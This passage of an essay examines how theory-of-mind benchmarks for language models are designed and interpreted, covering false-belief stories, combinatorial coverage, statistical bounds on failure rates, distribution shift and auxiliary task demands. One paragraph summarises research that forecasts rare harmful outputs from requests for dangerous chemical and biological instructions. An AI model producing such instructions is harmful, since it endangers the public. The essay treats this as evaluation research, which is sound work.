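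BigToM consists of stories that a language model wrote around a causal diagram, in which what a person sees affects what she believes, and her beliefs and desires affect what she does. Suppose Priya fills a watering can, and a colleague empties it. Priya notices this in one version of the story but not in another. A tester can ask what she believes or what she will do next, or describe what she does and ask what she must have believed. If a model answers wrongly, the tester can see which link it got wrong. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers to such questions resembled the human pattern.

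Both benchmarks make it clear what a failure would mean, but they do so by assuming the folk-theory account. Someone who thinks people understand each other by simulation would want different items. Both benchmarks also still compare the model's answers with the answers a person is supposed to give.

Muchovej and colleagues tried to do without that comparison. They argue that any theory, human or not, must be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it applies to different situations) and consistent (it gives the same account whether one reasons from mental states to actions or from actions to mental states).

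Their story about Jason comes from a small artificial world that they could test exhaustively. There are nine combinations of beliefs he can have about the two containers, nine combinations of actual contents, and three possibilities for what he likes, which makes 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 cases. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open. Its answers agreed best with a rule-based model that took beliefs, desires and costs into account. However, agreement was fairly easy to achieve because the nearby box was the right answer in 85% of cases.

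The researchers then translated every case into a world with different content. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, without knowing for certain what genre either film is. Waiting replaces walking, and film genres replace fruit. A model with an abstract theory should respond in the same way in both worlds. The table gives the correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two:

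| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and what he likes | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well, but inferences about desires hardly did. A benchmark of only false-belief stories would not have revealed this difference.

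The two worlds may be less equivalent than Muchovej and colleagues assume. Walking fifty steps to avoid a fruit one dislikes is reasonable, but waiting another 85 minutes to avoid a romantic film is less obviously so. The researchers expected correlations close to 1, but they give no correlation for people, whose answers might also differ between fruit and films.

Their test of consistency avoids this problem because it stays within one world. They described an action, had GPT-4o infer the mental state behind it, and checked whether GPT-4o would predict the same action from that mental state. A model with an odd theory could still pass if, for example, it wrongly inferred that a visitor who waits for a romance likes action films, but also predicted that someone who likes action films and has the same beliefs would wait. GPT-4o's predictions and inferences fell short of near-perfect agreement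 in both worlds. The researchers conclude that the two are unrelated, but this shortfall doesn't establish that.

They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so the scores are not direct evidence about the models of 2026. They expect other models to behave similarly, but accept that larger ones might develop a theory of mind.

### Whether a machine should have to work like a person

Critics of computation-matching can use an argument from Block. He imagines that people meet Martians, learn their languages, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians are not intelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as searching a list of stored conversations, so many other kinds could still be enough for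 intelligence.

On this view, f′ = f is too strict a standard. A model could work out what people believe using a general and accurate method that no human brain uses. It would fail computation-matching even though its answers would not come from a lookup table or a shortcut. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* also criticizes most benchmarks for implicitly assuming that models think like people, and recommends testing whether a model can adapt to a partner's behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues allow for a non-human theory in their criteria as well, and point out that theories of mind already differ between children and adults and, to some extent, between cultures.

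Hu and colleagues could reply that the human process is the only one known to work across the whole range of social life. If a model used it, that would be a good reason to expect sensible answers in situations nobody has tested. But similarity to people would then be evidence that the model will generalise, rather than a requirement for having the capacity. The comparison is also hard to make in practice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear what it would mean for activity spread across a network to be "the same" as a description of human reasoning steps.

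Similarity to people matters more when researchers use a model to study people. A psychologist who uses a language model to study how children acquire theory of mind needs f′ to resemble f, because a model that solves the stories differently from children may reveal little about them.

### Measuring before the theory is complete

Another objection is that scientists often measure something before they can define it. People used thermometers for about two hundred years before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. Physicists worked out the link with molecular motion largely after that. If they had waited for a definition, they would have lacked many of the measurements that led to one. Cronbach and Meehl took a similar view of psychology, accepting that researchers do not know exactly what anxiety is while they are still discovering how it behaves.

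The false-belief task supports the objection. It revealed a pattern in children's development that holds across many countries, although psychologists still disagree about how people infer beliefs. Ullman's variations exposed a weakness in GPT-3.5 without any formal account of f. Testing can therefore be useful without a complete theory. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to say which standard they are using and what else a test demands, not to stop testing until the theory is complete.

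Early thermometers, however, agreed with one another more closely than theory-of-mind tests do. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ by several degrees in between, but they rise and fall together, so physicists could treat the remaining disagreement as a problem to solve. Warnell and Redcay found no such agreement among theory-of-mind tests given to people, and a model's scores can be just as uneven across tests, as LLaMA2-70B's were in the study by Strachan and colleagues.

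## What a finite test can and cannot establish

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of theory of mind, they would still have to test for it with a limited number of stories, and critics could still object that no benchmark covers every scenario. That objection runs together three claims:

1. There are scenarios that nobody has tested.
2. The model fails some of them.
3. Those failures matter when people use the model.

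Only the first claim follows from a test being finite. A pocket calculator can multiply about 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers of up to eight digits, and checking them all at a million pairs a second would take over 300 years. That is no reason to think the calculator gets some of them wrong. The second claim needs evidence, such as GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag. The third also requires some idea of how often users bring such cases to the model and how serious a mistake would be for them.

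### Counting the combinations

Suppose a false-belief story has 20 features that can each be present or absent. For example, the container may be transparent, the character may be unable to read, or a friend may have told her what is inside. Each feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A benchmark with 1,000 items covers less than 0.1% of them, even if no two items share a combination.

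The chance that a test misses a weakness depends on how many features must coincide for the model to fail. If the model fails whenever the container is transparent, half of all combinations will expose the weakness, and a set of ten randomly chosen stories will miss it only once in 1,024 tries. If it fails only when two particular features are present, a quarter of the combinations will expose it. If it fails only at one exact setting of all 20 features, just one combination in about a million will expose it, and a benchmark of 1,000 items will almost certainly miss it.

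### Every pair of features in eight stories

Software testers face the same problem, because a program with 20 on/off settings also has over a million configurations. Researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, study a partial solution called combinatorial testing. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that in NIST studies from 1999 to 2004, most software failures depended on only one or two input values, and progressively fewer depended on three or more. For instance, a program might fail only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that for one web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value, about 70% on one or two, and almost 90% on three or fewer.

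Testers can cover every combination within each small group of features, such as each pair, instead of every combination of all the features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both present, only the first, only the second, or neither), which makes 760 settings. A single story covers 190 of these at once. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the smallest number of tests that covers them all. Seven tests are enough for up to 15 features and eight for up to 35, so 20 features need eight stories.

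The eight stories are easy to construct. In the first, every feature is absent. For each feature, the tester then picks four of the other seven stories in which it will be present. There are 35 ways to pick four stories out of seven, so each of the 20 features can have a different four. This table shows four of the 20:

| Story | Container is transparent | Character cannot read | A friend has told her what is inside | She filled the container herself |
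| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes |

Any two features appear in all four combinations of present and absent across the eight stories. Both are absent from story 1. Each is present in four of the other seven stories, and since 4 + 4 is more than 7, at least one story has both. Their two sets of four stories differ, so each feature also appears at least once without the other.

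A large test can cover less than a small, planned one. According to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft still left about 6% of the possible pairs of settings untested.

NIST warns that covering every pair of features is not enough, because some failures occur only when more than two features coincide, but it has not seen one that needed more than six. Covering larger combinations takes more tests, though still far fewer than testing every configuration. For 16 features, Lawrence and colleagues report that covering every combination of six takes a minimum of between 120 and 179 tests, compared with 65,536 to test every possible configuration.

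NIST's evidence comes from conventional programs, whose programmers wrote explicit conditions such as "if the altitude is 0". A language model has no such list of conditions, so its failures may depend on many features at once or on the exact wording. It may also pass by luck, since a model that guesses between two containers has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight stories right. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model handles that setting reliably. Some combinations may also not make sense. For example, a character who cannot read is unlikely to have written the label.

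The more serious limitation is that the eight stories cover only the features on the tester's list. Nobody would have listed the stray space that changed GPT-3.5's answer about what Sam loves eating. NIST's guarantees likewise hold only if the tester has modelled the inputs properly. Software testers can check this by measuring which branches of the program's code their tests run. If many branches never run, the list needs revision. A language model has no comparable branches to count, so the list has to come from a theory of the capacity being tested, and psychologists disagree about that theory.

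The share of possible scenarios that a benchmark covers depends on which features are used to distinguish them. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million combinations, and 1,000 items cover less than 0.1% of them. With ten features, there are only 1,024 combinations, and the same 1,000 items could cover 98% of them. Neither percentage means much without a reason for choosing those features.

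### What a thousand correct answers show

A tester doesn't need a list of features if they draw test items at random from the cases that will come up in use, such as real conversations with a chatbot. If the model gets a share p of those cases wrong, it passes one randomly drawn case with probability 1 − p and all n independently drawn cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a long run of passes becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the observed run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

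p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

| Correct answers in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would allow in ten million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 3.1 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,000 |

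A perfect score on 1,000 items is therefore compatible with about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. No test of realistic size can rule out very rare failures, because lowering the limit to one failure in ten million would take about 30 million correct answers in a row.

The model's true failure rate may be zero, so the limit is not an estimate of how often it fails. A different calculation, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 passes, it gives the next case a 1/1,002 chance of failure, or about 0.1%. Starting with a strong presumption for or against the model would give a different figure.

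The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If a benchmark asks 20 questions about each of 50 stories, and a model that misunderstands a story gets all 20 wrong, the 1,000 questions carry little more information than 50 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. The limit also rises if a developer tries many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. With 100 versions, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be up to 100 times as high, so the tester has to solve 100 × (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 0.76% for 1,000 independent items.

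Whether 30,000 failures would matter depends on how much harm each one does. A chatbot's mistake about who knows of a surprise party is usually a nuisance. But a chatbot that drafts hospital letters could wrongly treat a patient's brother as already knowing the diagnosis, and reveal it to him. Far fewer than 30,000 mistakes of that kind could be too many.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

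The calculation above uses only whether the model passed each item. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so one that passes once may still have a 1% chance of failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every question in the test.

They then look at how it grows among the worst questions. Write p now for the failure probability of a single question. In their data, the quantity −ln p for the worst question shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In an invented example, suppose it halves each time:

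| Failure probability exceeded by one question in ... | −ln p | p | How the tester knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | forecast |

A test with 1,000 questions would probably show no failures if the model answered each question once. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 questions would likely include one that the model gets wrong more than a third of the time.

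To make a real forecast, Jones and colleagues give each question the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b

where 1/n is the share of questions that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The branch of statistics that deals with extremes, such as the height of the worst flood in a century, offers a reason to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

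The researchers tested the method on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

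With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten questions happen to score highest. Even so, the method can reveal a risk of failures that a pass mark would not.

Researchers could apply Jones and colleagues' method to false-belief stories by recording the probability that a model assigns to the wrong container, as Kosinski and Ullman recorded probabilities for "popcorn" and "chocolate". Jones and colleagues did not test social reasoning. They assumed that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, so if every story in the sample has an opaque container, researchers cannot use even very precise probabilities to predict how the model will handle transparent ones.

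Searching for failures, as ExploreToM does, avoids this reliance on a random sample. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice and miss others because it covers the wrong cases. A successful search therefore proves the second of the three claims without settling the third.

### When the cases in use differ from the test

Under a distribution shift, the test score no longer directly estimates the failure rate in use, but it still gives some assurance if the shift is small. Let P be the distribution of the test items and Q the distribution of the cases in use. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of scenarios.

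Now let F be the set of scenarios that the model gets wrong. Its error on the test is P(F), and its error in use is Q(F). These are two probabilities of the same set, so they cannot differ by more than the total variation distance:

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q)

The result holds for any model that treats a scenario the same way in both settings, as long as the right answer doesn't change.

Suppose 2% of the stories in a test have transparent containers, but 30% of the cases in use do, and the stories are otherwise alike. The distance between the two distributions is 0.28. A model that gets every opaque container right and every transparent one wrong will have an error rate of 2% on the test and 30% in use, which is the maximum possible, 2% + 28%. A second model with the same error rate on the test, but with its mistakes spread evenly over both kinds of story, would still have an error rate of 2%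 in use.

Adding test items does not shrink the second term. After 1,000 correct answers on randomly drawn test stories, the upper limit on the error rate in use is 0.3% + 28% = 28.3%, and after 30 million it is still about 28%. A tester who suspects such a shift would do better to add stories with transparent containers than to write more of the usual kind.

The bound becomes useless when the two sources have no scenarios in common, because the distance is then 1. Hardly any sentence from ToMi's templates will appear word for word in a real conversation, for example, so a bound based on exact text allows any error rate. The 0.28 in the example is low only because the calculation groups stories by container, on the assumption that nothing else about them differs. That assumption again requires a judgement about which features matter.

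### Equal scores, different behaviour

The two imaginary models in the last example had the same test score but very different error rates in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that this also happens with real models. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new items from the training distribution. Which of these models the procedure produces is more or less arbitrary, even if they behave differently outside that distribution.

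Training data may reward a good rule and a bad one equally, as false-belief stories do when the character is wrong in every one. This differs from the usual account of shortcuts, in which the data reward a bad rule.

D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this growth rate but not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

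The researchers looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was more than 20 times as large, at 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated images.

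An experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, is closer to the tests of social reasoning. Researchers trained 100 versions to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. The versions' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then measured how far each version's choice depended on the pronoun's gender in sentences where one of the two people had a stated profession. The correlation between this dependence and the actual share of women in the profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Versions with nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test therefore relied on a stereotype to quite different degrees.

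These experiments show that a tester cannot assume that two models with the same score, or two training runs of the same model, will respond alike to a change. If a developer retrains a model that passed a set of altered stories, someone has to test it on those stories again. The results don't show that underspecification causes most failures after a shift. All 50 image classifiers did badly on pixelated images, so most of the fall from 76% to 20% must have another cause. The models are also small and old by today's standards.

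### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer each published a version of the theorem in the 1990s. People sometimes cite it to argue that success on tested cases can never support a conclusion about untested ones.

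*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with an example about bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six of them and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Either both are tasty, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Whatever the learner predicts will be entirely right in one of these four cases, half right in two, and entirely wrong in one. Averaged over the four cases, the prediction is half right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

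The average has this result because it weights all four possibilities equally, even if all six bowls so far were tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who described this assumption as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". The theorem does not show that we live in such a universe. Wolpert himself wrote that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

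The same assumption, applied to people, would make a child's correct answers about Sally irrelevant to how the child will answer about Maxi. But in false-belief stories, what a character believes generally depends on what she has seen and heard, whether the object is a marble or a piece of chocolate. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner that prefers simple rules can do well on all problems with enough structure.

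A preference for simplicity can still lead a model to learn the wrong rule. "Name the container without the marble" is simpler than keeping track of who saw what, so if both fit the training stories, the model may learn the shortcut.

A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. For every algorithm that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every learner therefore needs some assumptions about the problems it will face. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods make these assumptions explicit, because the user supplies a restricted set of possible rules along with the data. Mathematicians can then prove that the method does well relative to that set.

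### Restricting the possible rules

With such a restriction, a few test items can support a claim about infinitely many cases. Take Ullman's machine that may or may not have learned to multiply. Suppose an engineer knows from its design that, for two numbers x and y, it always computes

f(x, y) = a + bx + cy + dxy

but does not know the constants a, b, c and d. Four questions are enough to find them. If the machine answers 0 for 0 × 0, then a = 0. If it also answers 0 for 1 × 0 and 0 × 1, then b and c are 0. If it answers 1 for 1 × 1, then d = 1. The machine therefore computes xy for every pair of numbers, and the engineer knows it will answer 55,593 for 213 × 261 without asking.

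If we don't know how the machine was designed, the same four answers prove very little. A machine that always gives the smaller of the two numbers would also answer 0, 0, 0 and 1. Asking it 2 × 2 would show the difference, because it would answer 2, but a machine that has memorised the multiplication table would pass that test too.

The same reasoning applies to stories. Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box in each of the four stories below. The table shows where a model following each of five rules would say Sally will look.

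| Rule | Sally is away | Sally stays and watches | Sally leaves but watches through the keyhole | Sally is away, but Anne phones to tell her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name where the marble is | box (wrong) | box | box | box |
| Name where Sally put it | basket | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) |
| Name the old place if Sally left the room, otherwise the new one | basket | box | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) |
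| Name where Sally last saw it | basket | box | box | basket (wrong) |
| Work out what Sally believes | basket | box | box | box |

If a model had to be using one of these five rules, the first and last stories would be enough to tell whether it was using the fifth, because only a model that works out what Sally believes gets both right. A hundred more stories in which Sally is simply away wouldn't help, because four of the five rules give the right answer to all of them.

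But nobody has shown that these are the only candidates. A sixth rule could be to name the place where Sally last saw the marble unless someone phones her. It would pass all four stories and fail when Anne leaves a note. A tester can write a story to expose each shortcut that anyone thinks of, as Kosinski did with his true-belief controls, but passing those stories rules out only the shortcuts they were designed to expose.

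What psychologists already know about other children makes many odd rules implausible as explanations of a child's answers. Narrowing the possible explanations of a language model's answers also requires some knowledge from outside those answers. For example, a model is too small to contain Block's list of every possible conversation, but it could still combine memorised plots, shortcuts and genuine reasoning about beliefs in a great many ways.

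## Whether failure after a small change shows that the capacity is missing

A model's wrong answers can be as hard to explain as its right ones. GPT-3.5 answered that Sam believed a transparent bag of popcorn held chocolate. It may have been unable to work out what she knew, or something else in the story or the test may have caused the mistake. One possibility is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the capacity under study, such as memory for a long story or knowledge of physics. The table lists five explanations and a way to check each.

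| Possible explanation | What may have happened | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing capacity | The model names what the label says, whatever Sam can see | See whether it still fails after the other four checks |
| Auxiliary demand | It doesn't realise that people can see through clear plastic | Ask whether the popcorn is visible from outside |
| Sensitivity to wording | A stray space or an unusual phrase changed the answer | Repeat the story in many wordings with the same meaning |
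| Misleading cue | The word "yet" made the label seem important | Remove the word and ask again |
| Faulty answer key | A competent reader could defend the "wrong" answer | Put the same question to people |

More than one of these explanations may apply. None of the checks detects a missing capacity directly, so researchers can only become more confident that the capacity is missing as they rule out the other explanations.

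### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do in a particular test. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 5 of 51 people made a mistake on the new false-belief stories, usually because they gave an answer, such as "He'll look in the room", that didn't specify which of the two hiding places they meant. We wouldn't conclude from these mistakes that the five people don't understand false beliefs.

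People's own knowledge can also distort their answers. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Birch and Bloom in which adults judged where a character with a false belief would search for an object. Those who knew the object's true location overestimated the probability that the character would look there.

Strachan and colleagues used the distinction to explain why GPT-4 tended not to commit to an answer on faux pas stories like the one about the new curtains. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew about the offending fact. The researchers tested three explanations with a follow-up question about whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. If GPT-4 could not make the inference, it should not produce the right answer. If it could not choose between the possibilities, it should present several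 as equally plausible. If it was merely too cautious, it should answer correctly, and it did so every time.

Someone defending a model could blame any failure on performance rather than a missing capacity. This explanation is worth taking seriously only if it predicts that the model will succeed once the interfering demand is removed, as the explanation from caution did. The researcher also has to remove the demand without giving the answer away. Pi and colleagues did not quite manage this when they told GPT-4 that the character recognizes what is in the transparent container.

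Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish making a test purer from making it easier. In an arithmetic test, using smaller numbers makes the calculation easier. Replacing a word problem with a plain sum removes the need to interpret the text but leaves the calculation just as hard. Similarly, a story can explain that clear plastic is see-through and still leave the reader to work out what Sam believes.

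The reason for a failure matters less when a model is to be used where mistakes could hurt people. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer may then want the model to succeed however complicated the situation is. They ask for pure tests when the goal is to understand what a model can do.

### How the method of testing affects the score

Babies of six to nine months can't talk yet, but they can look towards an object that somebody names. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank asked whether demanding tests similarly hide the abilities of weaker language models more than those of stronger ones.

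They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, none of which had received any fine-tuning. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one:

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a pattern of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Compare the probabilities it gives to set options |
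| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes an answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word is most likely to come next | Measure the word's probability after the passage |
| Judging grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In one question of the second kind, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though the tempting answer is $3.

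For the three abilities that they scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the difference between the methods, which they call the demand gap, in log odds. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right with the less demanding method and a share *b* with the more demanding one, then

demand gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))

Suppose a small model scores 80% and 50% with the two methods. Its gap is ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. A larger model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of ln 19 − ln 9 = 0.75.

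The gap was generally smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for resisting the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one model with 7 billion weights, taken at different points in its training, on digit patterns and word prediction. The less demanding method revealed both abilities earlier in training.

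None of the four abilities Hu and Frank tested is theory of mind, and they relied on intuition to decide which methods were more demanding. If the pattern also holds for social reasoning, a small model's failure to write the right answer is weak evidence that it cannot reason about beliefs. Their results give less reason to discount GPT-3.5's failures, because Ullman had already used the less demanding method, comparing the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate". If an auxiliary demand caused those failures, it was probably in the stories, such as the need to know what people can see through clear plastic.

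### Words that point to the wrong answer

Hu and colleagues examine a story from the dataset that Shapira's team based on Ullman's changes. In the story, a hard drive contains only audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files". A new engineer finds the drive, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" may lead readers to expect that someone will be confused.

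The word "yet" also introduces the label in Kosinski's original popcorn story, where Sam is mistaken. A model that treats "yet" as a sign of a false belief would therefore get the original right and the altered version wrong for the same reason. Researchers could check this by deleting "yet" from both stories. If the model relies on the word, its score on the original should fall and its score on the altered version should rise. Hu and colleagues suggest the cue as a possible explanation but did not run this experiment.

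Hu and colleagues also suspect that turning an acted scene into text can create misleading cues. A child watching two dolls can ignore whatever seems unimportant, but readers of a written story assume that each detail matters because somebody chose to mention it. To illustrate this, they use a deliberately contrived version of the transparent-bag story, which adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. This is obvious, but stating it suggests that she will have to rely on the label.

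People probably respond to such hints too, though Hu and colleagues think people may be better at ignoring them when they know they are taking a test. Shapira and colleagues suggested that training models to be helpful makes them read too much into small details. If so, a model could misjudge what Sam believes partly because it is trying to work out what the writer meant, which is itself a kind of social reasoning.

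### How people do on the altered stories

Ullman called his changes trivial and assumed that people would cope with them. But when Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people one altered story each, people also failed half of the changes, which presumably means that they did badly on half of the stories. The researchers aimed for about 50 people per story, or roughly 15 stories, and collected 225 responses from each model.

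Hu and colleagues add in a footnote that the models did significantly worse than people. They leave open whether to emphasize this gap or the fact that neither people nor models are perfect on these stories. That depends on which stories each group failed. A model's failure is poor evidence against it if most people also get the story wrong, but counts for more if people do well, since a reader with theory of mind can evidently solve the story as written.

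The comparison also needs scores on the unaltered stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, reports that earlier research found models scoring below people even on standard versions of the task. A fair comparison would subtract the drop in people's scores from the drop in the model's. If, for example, people fell from 95% to 70% after a change and a model fell from 90% to 30%, only 35 points of the model's 60-point drop would be in excess of the drop for people.

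Even this would not fully explain the excess. Strachan and colleagues point out that the altered stories also change physical facts. A person or model that answers the transparent-bag story incorrectly may be following the familiar plot or may not have thought about transparency.

Researchers can also wrongly assume that people's scores are close to perfect. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people and models had to influence what others believed by planning and acting, which is harder than answering a question about a story. The published statistics imply that people succeeded in about 55% of the false-belief tasks and GPT-5 in about 80%. Without the human figure, a reader might think GPT-5 did worse than people, when it scored about 25 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 48%, which was not significantly different from the human rate.

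### Several questions about one conversation

Another way to investigate a failure is to ask for the same inference in different forms. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, wrote conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. For example, someone might leave, miss a piece of news and come back later. The model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question:

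- what a participant believes about the missed information;
- which participants could answer a question about it;
- which participants have access to it.

The model answers some questions by choosing between options and others by saying yes or no, writing a free answer or listing names. For every question, it has to work out who was present when somebody said something. Kim and colleagues use the questions to detect what they call an illusory theory of mind, in which a model answers one form of the question correctly and another wrongly. Their strictest score, like the one proposed for ToMi, requires the model to answer every question in a set correctly.

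The strict score can be low even if most answers are right. Suppose each set has five questions about one conversation and a model answers 92% of all questions correctly. If its mistakes are scattered at random, it will get all five right in only about 66% of sets (0.92⁵). If it instead misunderstands 8% of the conversations and gets every question about them wrong, it will get all five right in 92% of sets. Comparing the strict score with the average helps show whether mistakes come from misunderstanding whole conversations or vary from question to question.

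In 2023, GPT-4 had the highest strict score of any model, 12.3%, compared with 87.5% for the graduate students who provided the human baseline. In a rerun posted online in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

The comparison is only approximate. The rerun used 174 of the 870 sets, so chance alone could move GPT-5.5's score by about seven points in either direction. It also used another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to grade the answers, while the original benchmark used simpler programs that matched words or measured text similarity. Some of the improvement since 2023 could come from the new grader, and nobody remeasured human performance with it.

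The newer models did much better when they chose between two descriptions of a belief than when they listed everyone who knew something. People scored nearly the same in both formats, perhaps because they answer from one stable picture of who knows what. The models may lack such a picture, but lists are also harder to get exactly right. With five participants, a model that judges each one correctly 98% of the time will produce a perfect list only about 90% of the time. A useful control would be to ask for a list that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, such as everyone who mentioned a pet. If the model does just as badly on that, the list format is probably the problem.

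The wrong answers in the rerun seem to have more than one cause. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing what Josue had said. That looks like a real failure to track knowledge. GPT-5.5 sometimes left people who had been present off a list because they had not explicitly shown that they knew something, which resembles GPT-4's excessive caution about the curtains.

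In another case, the answer key is doubtful. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, he believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. A model answered that he believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as good as the official one, and it accounts for a false belief that the key leaves out.

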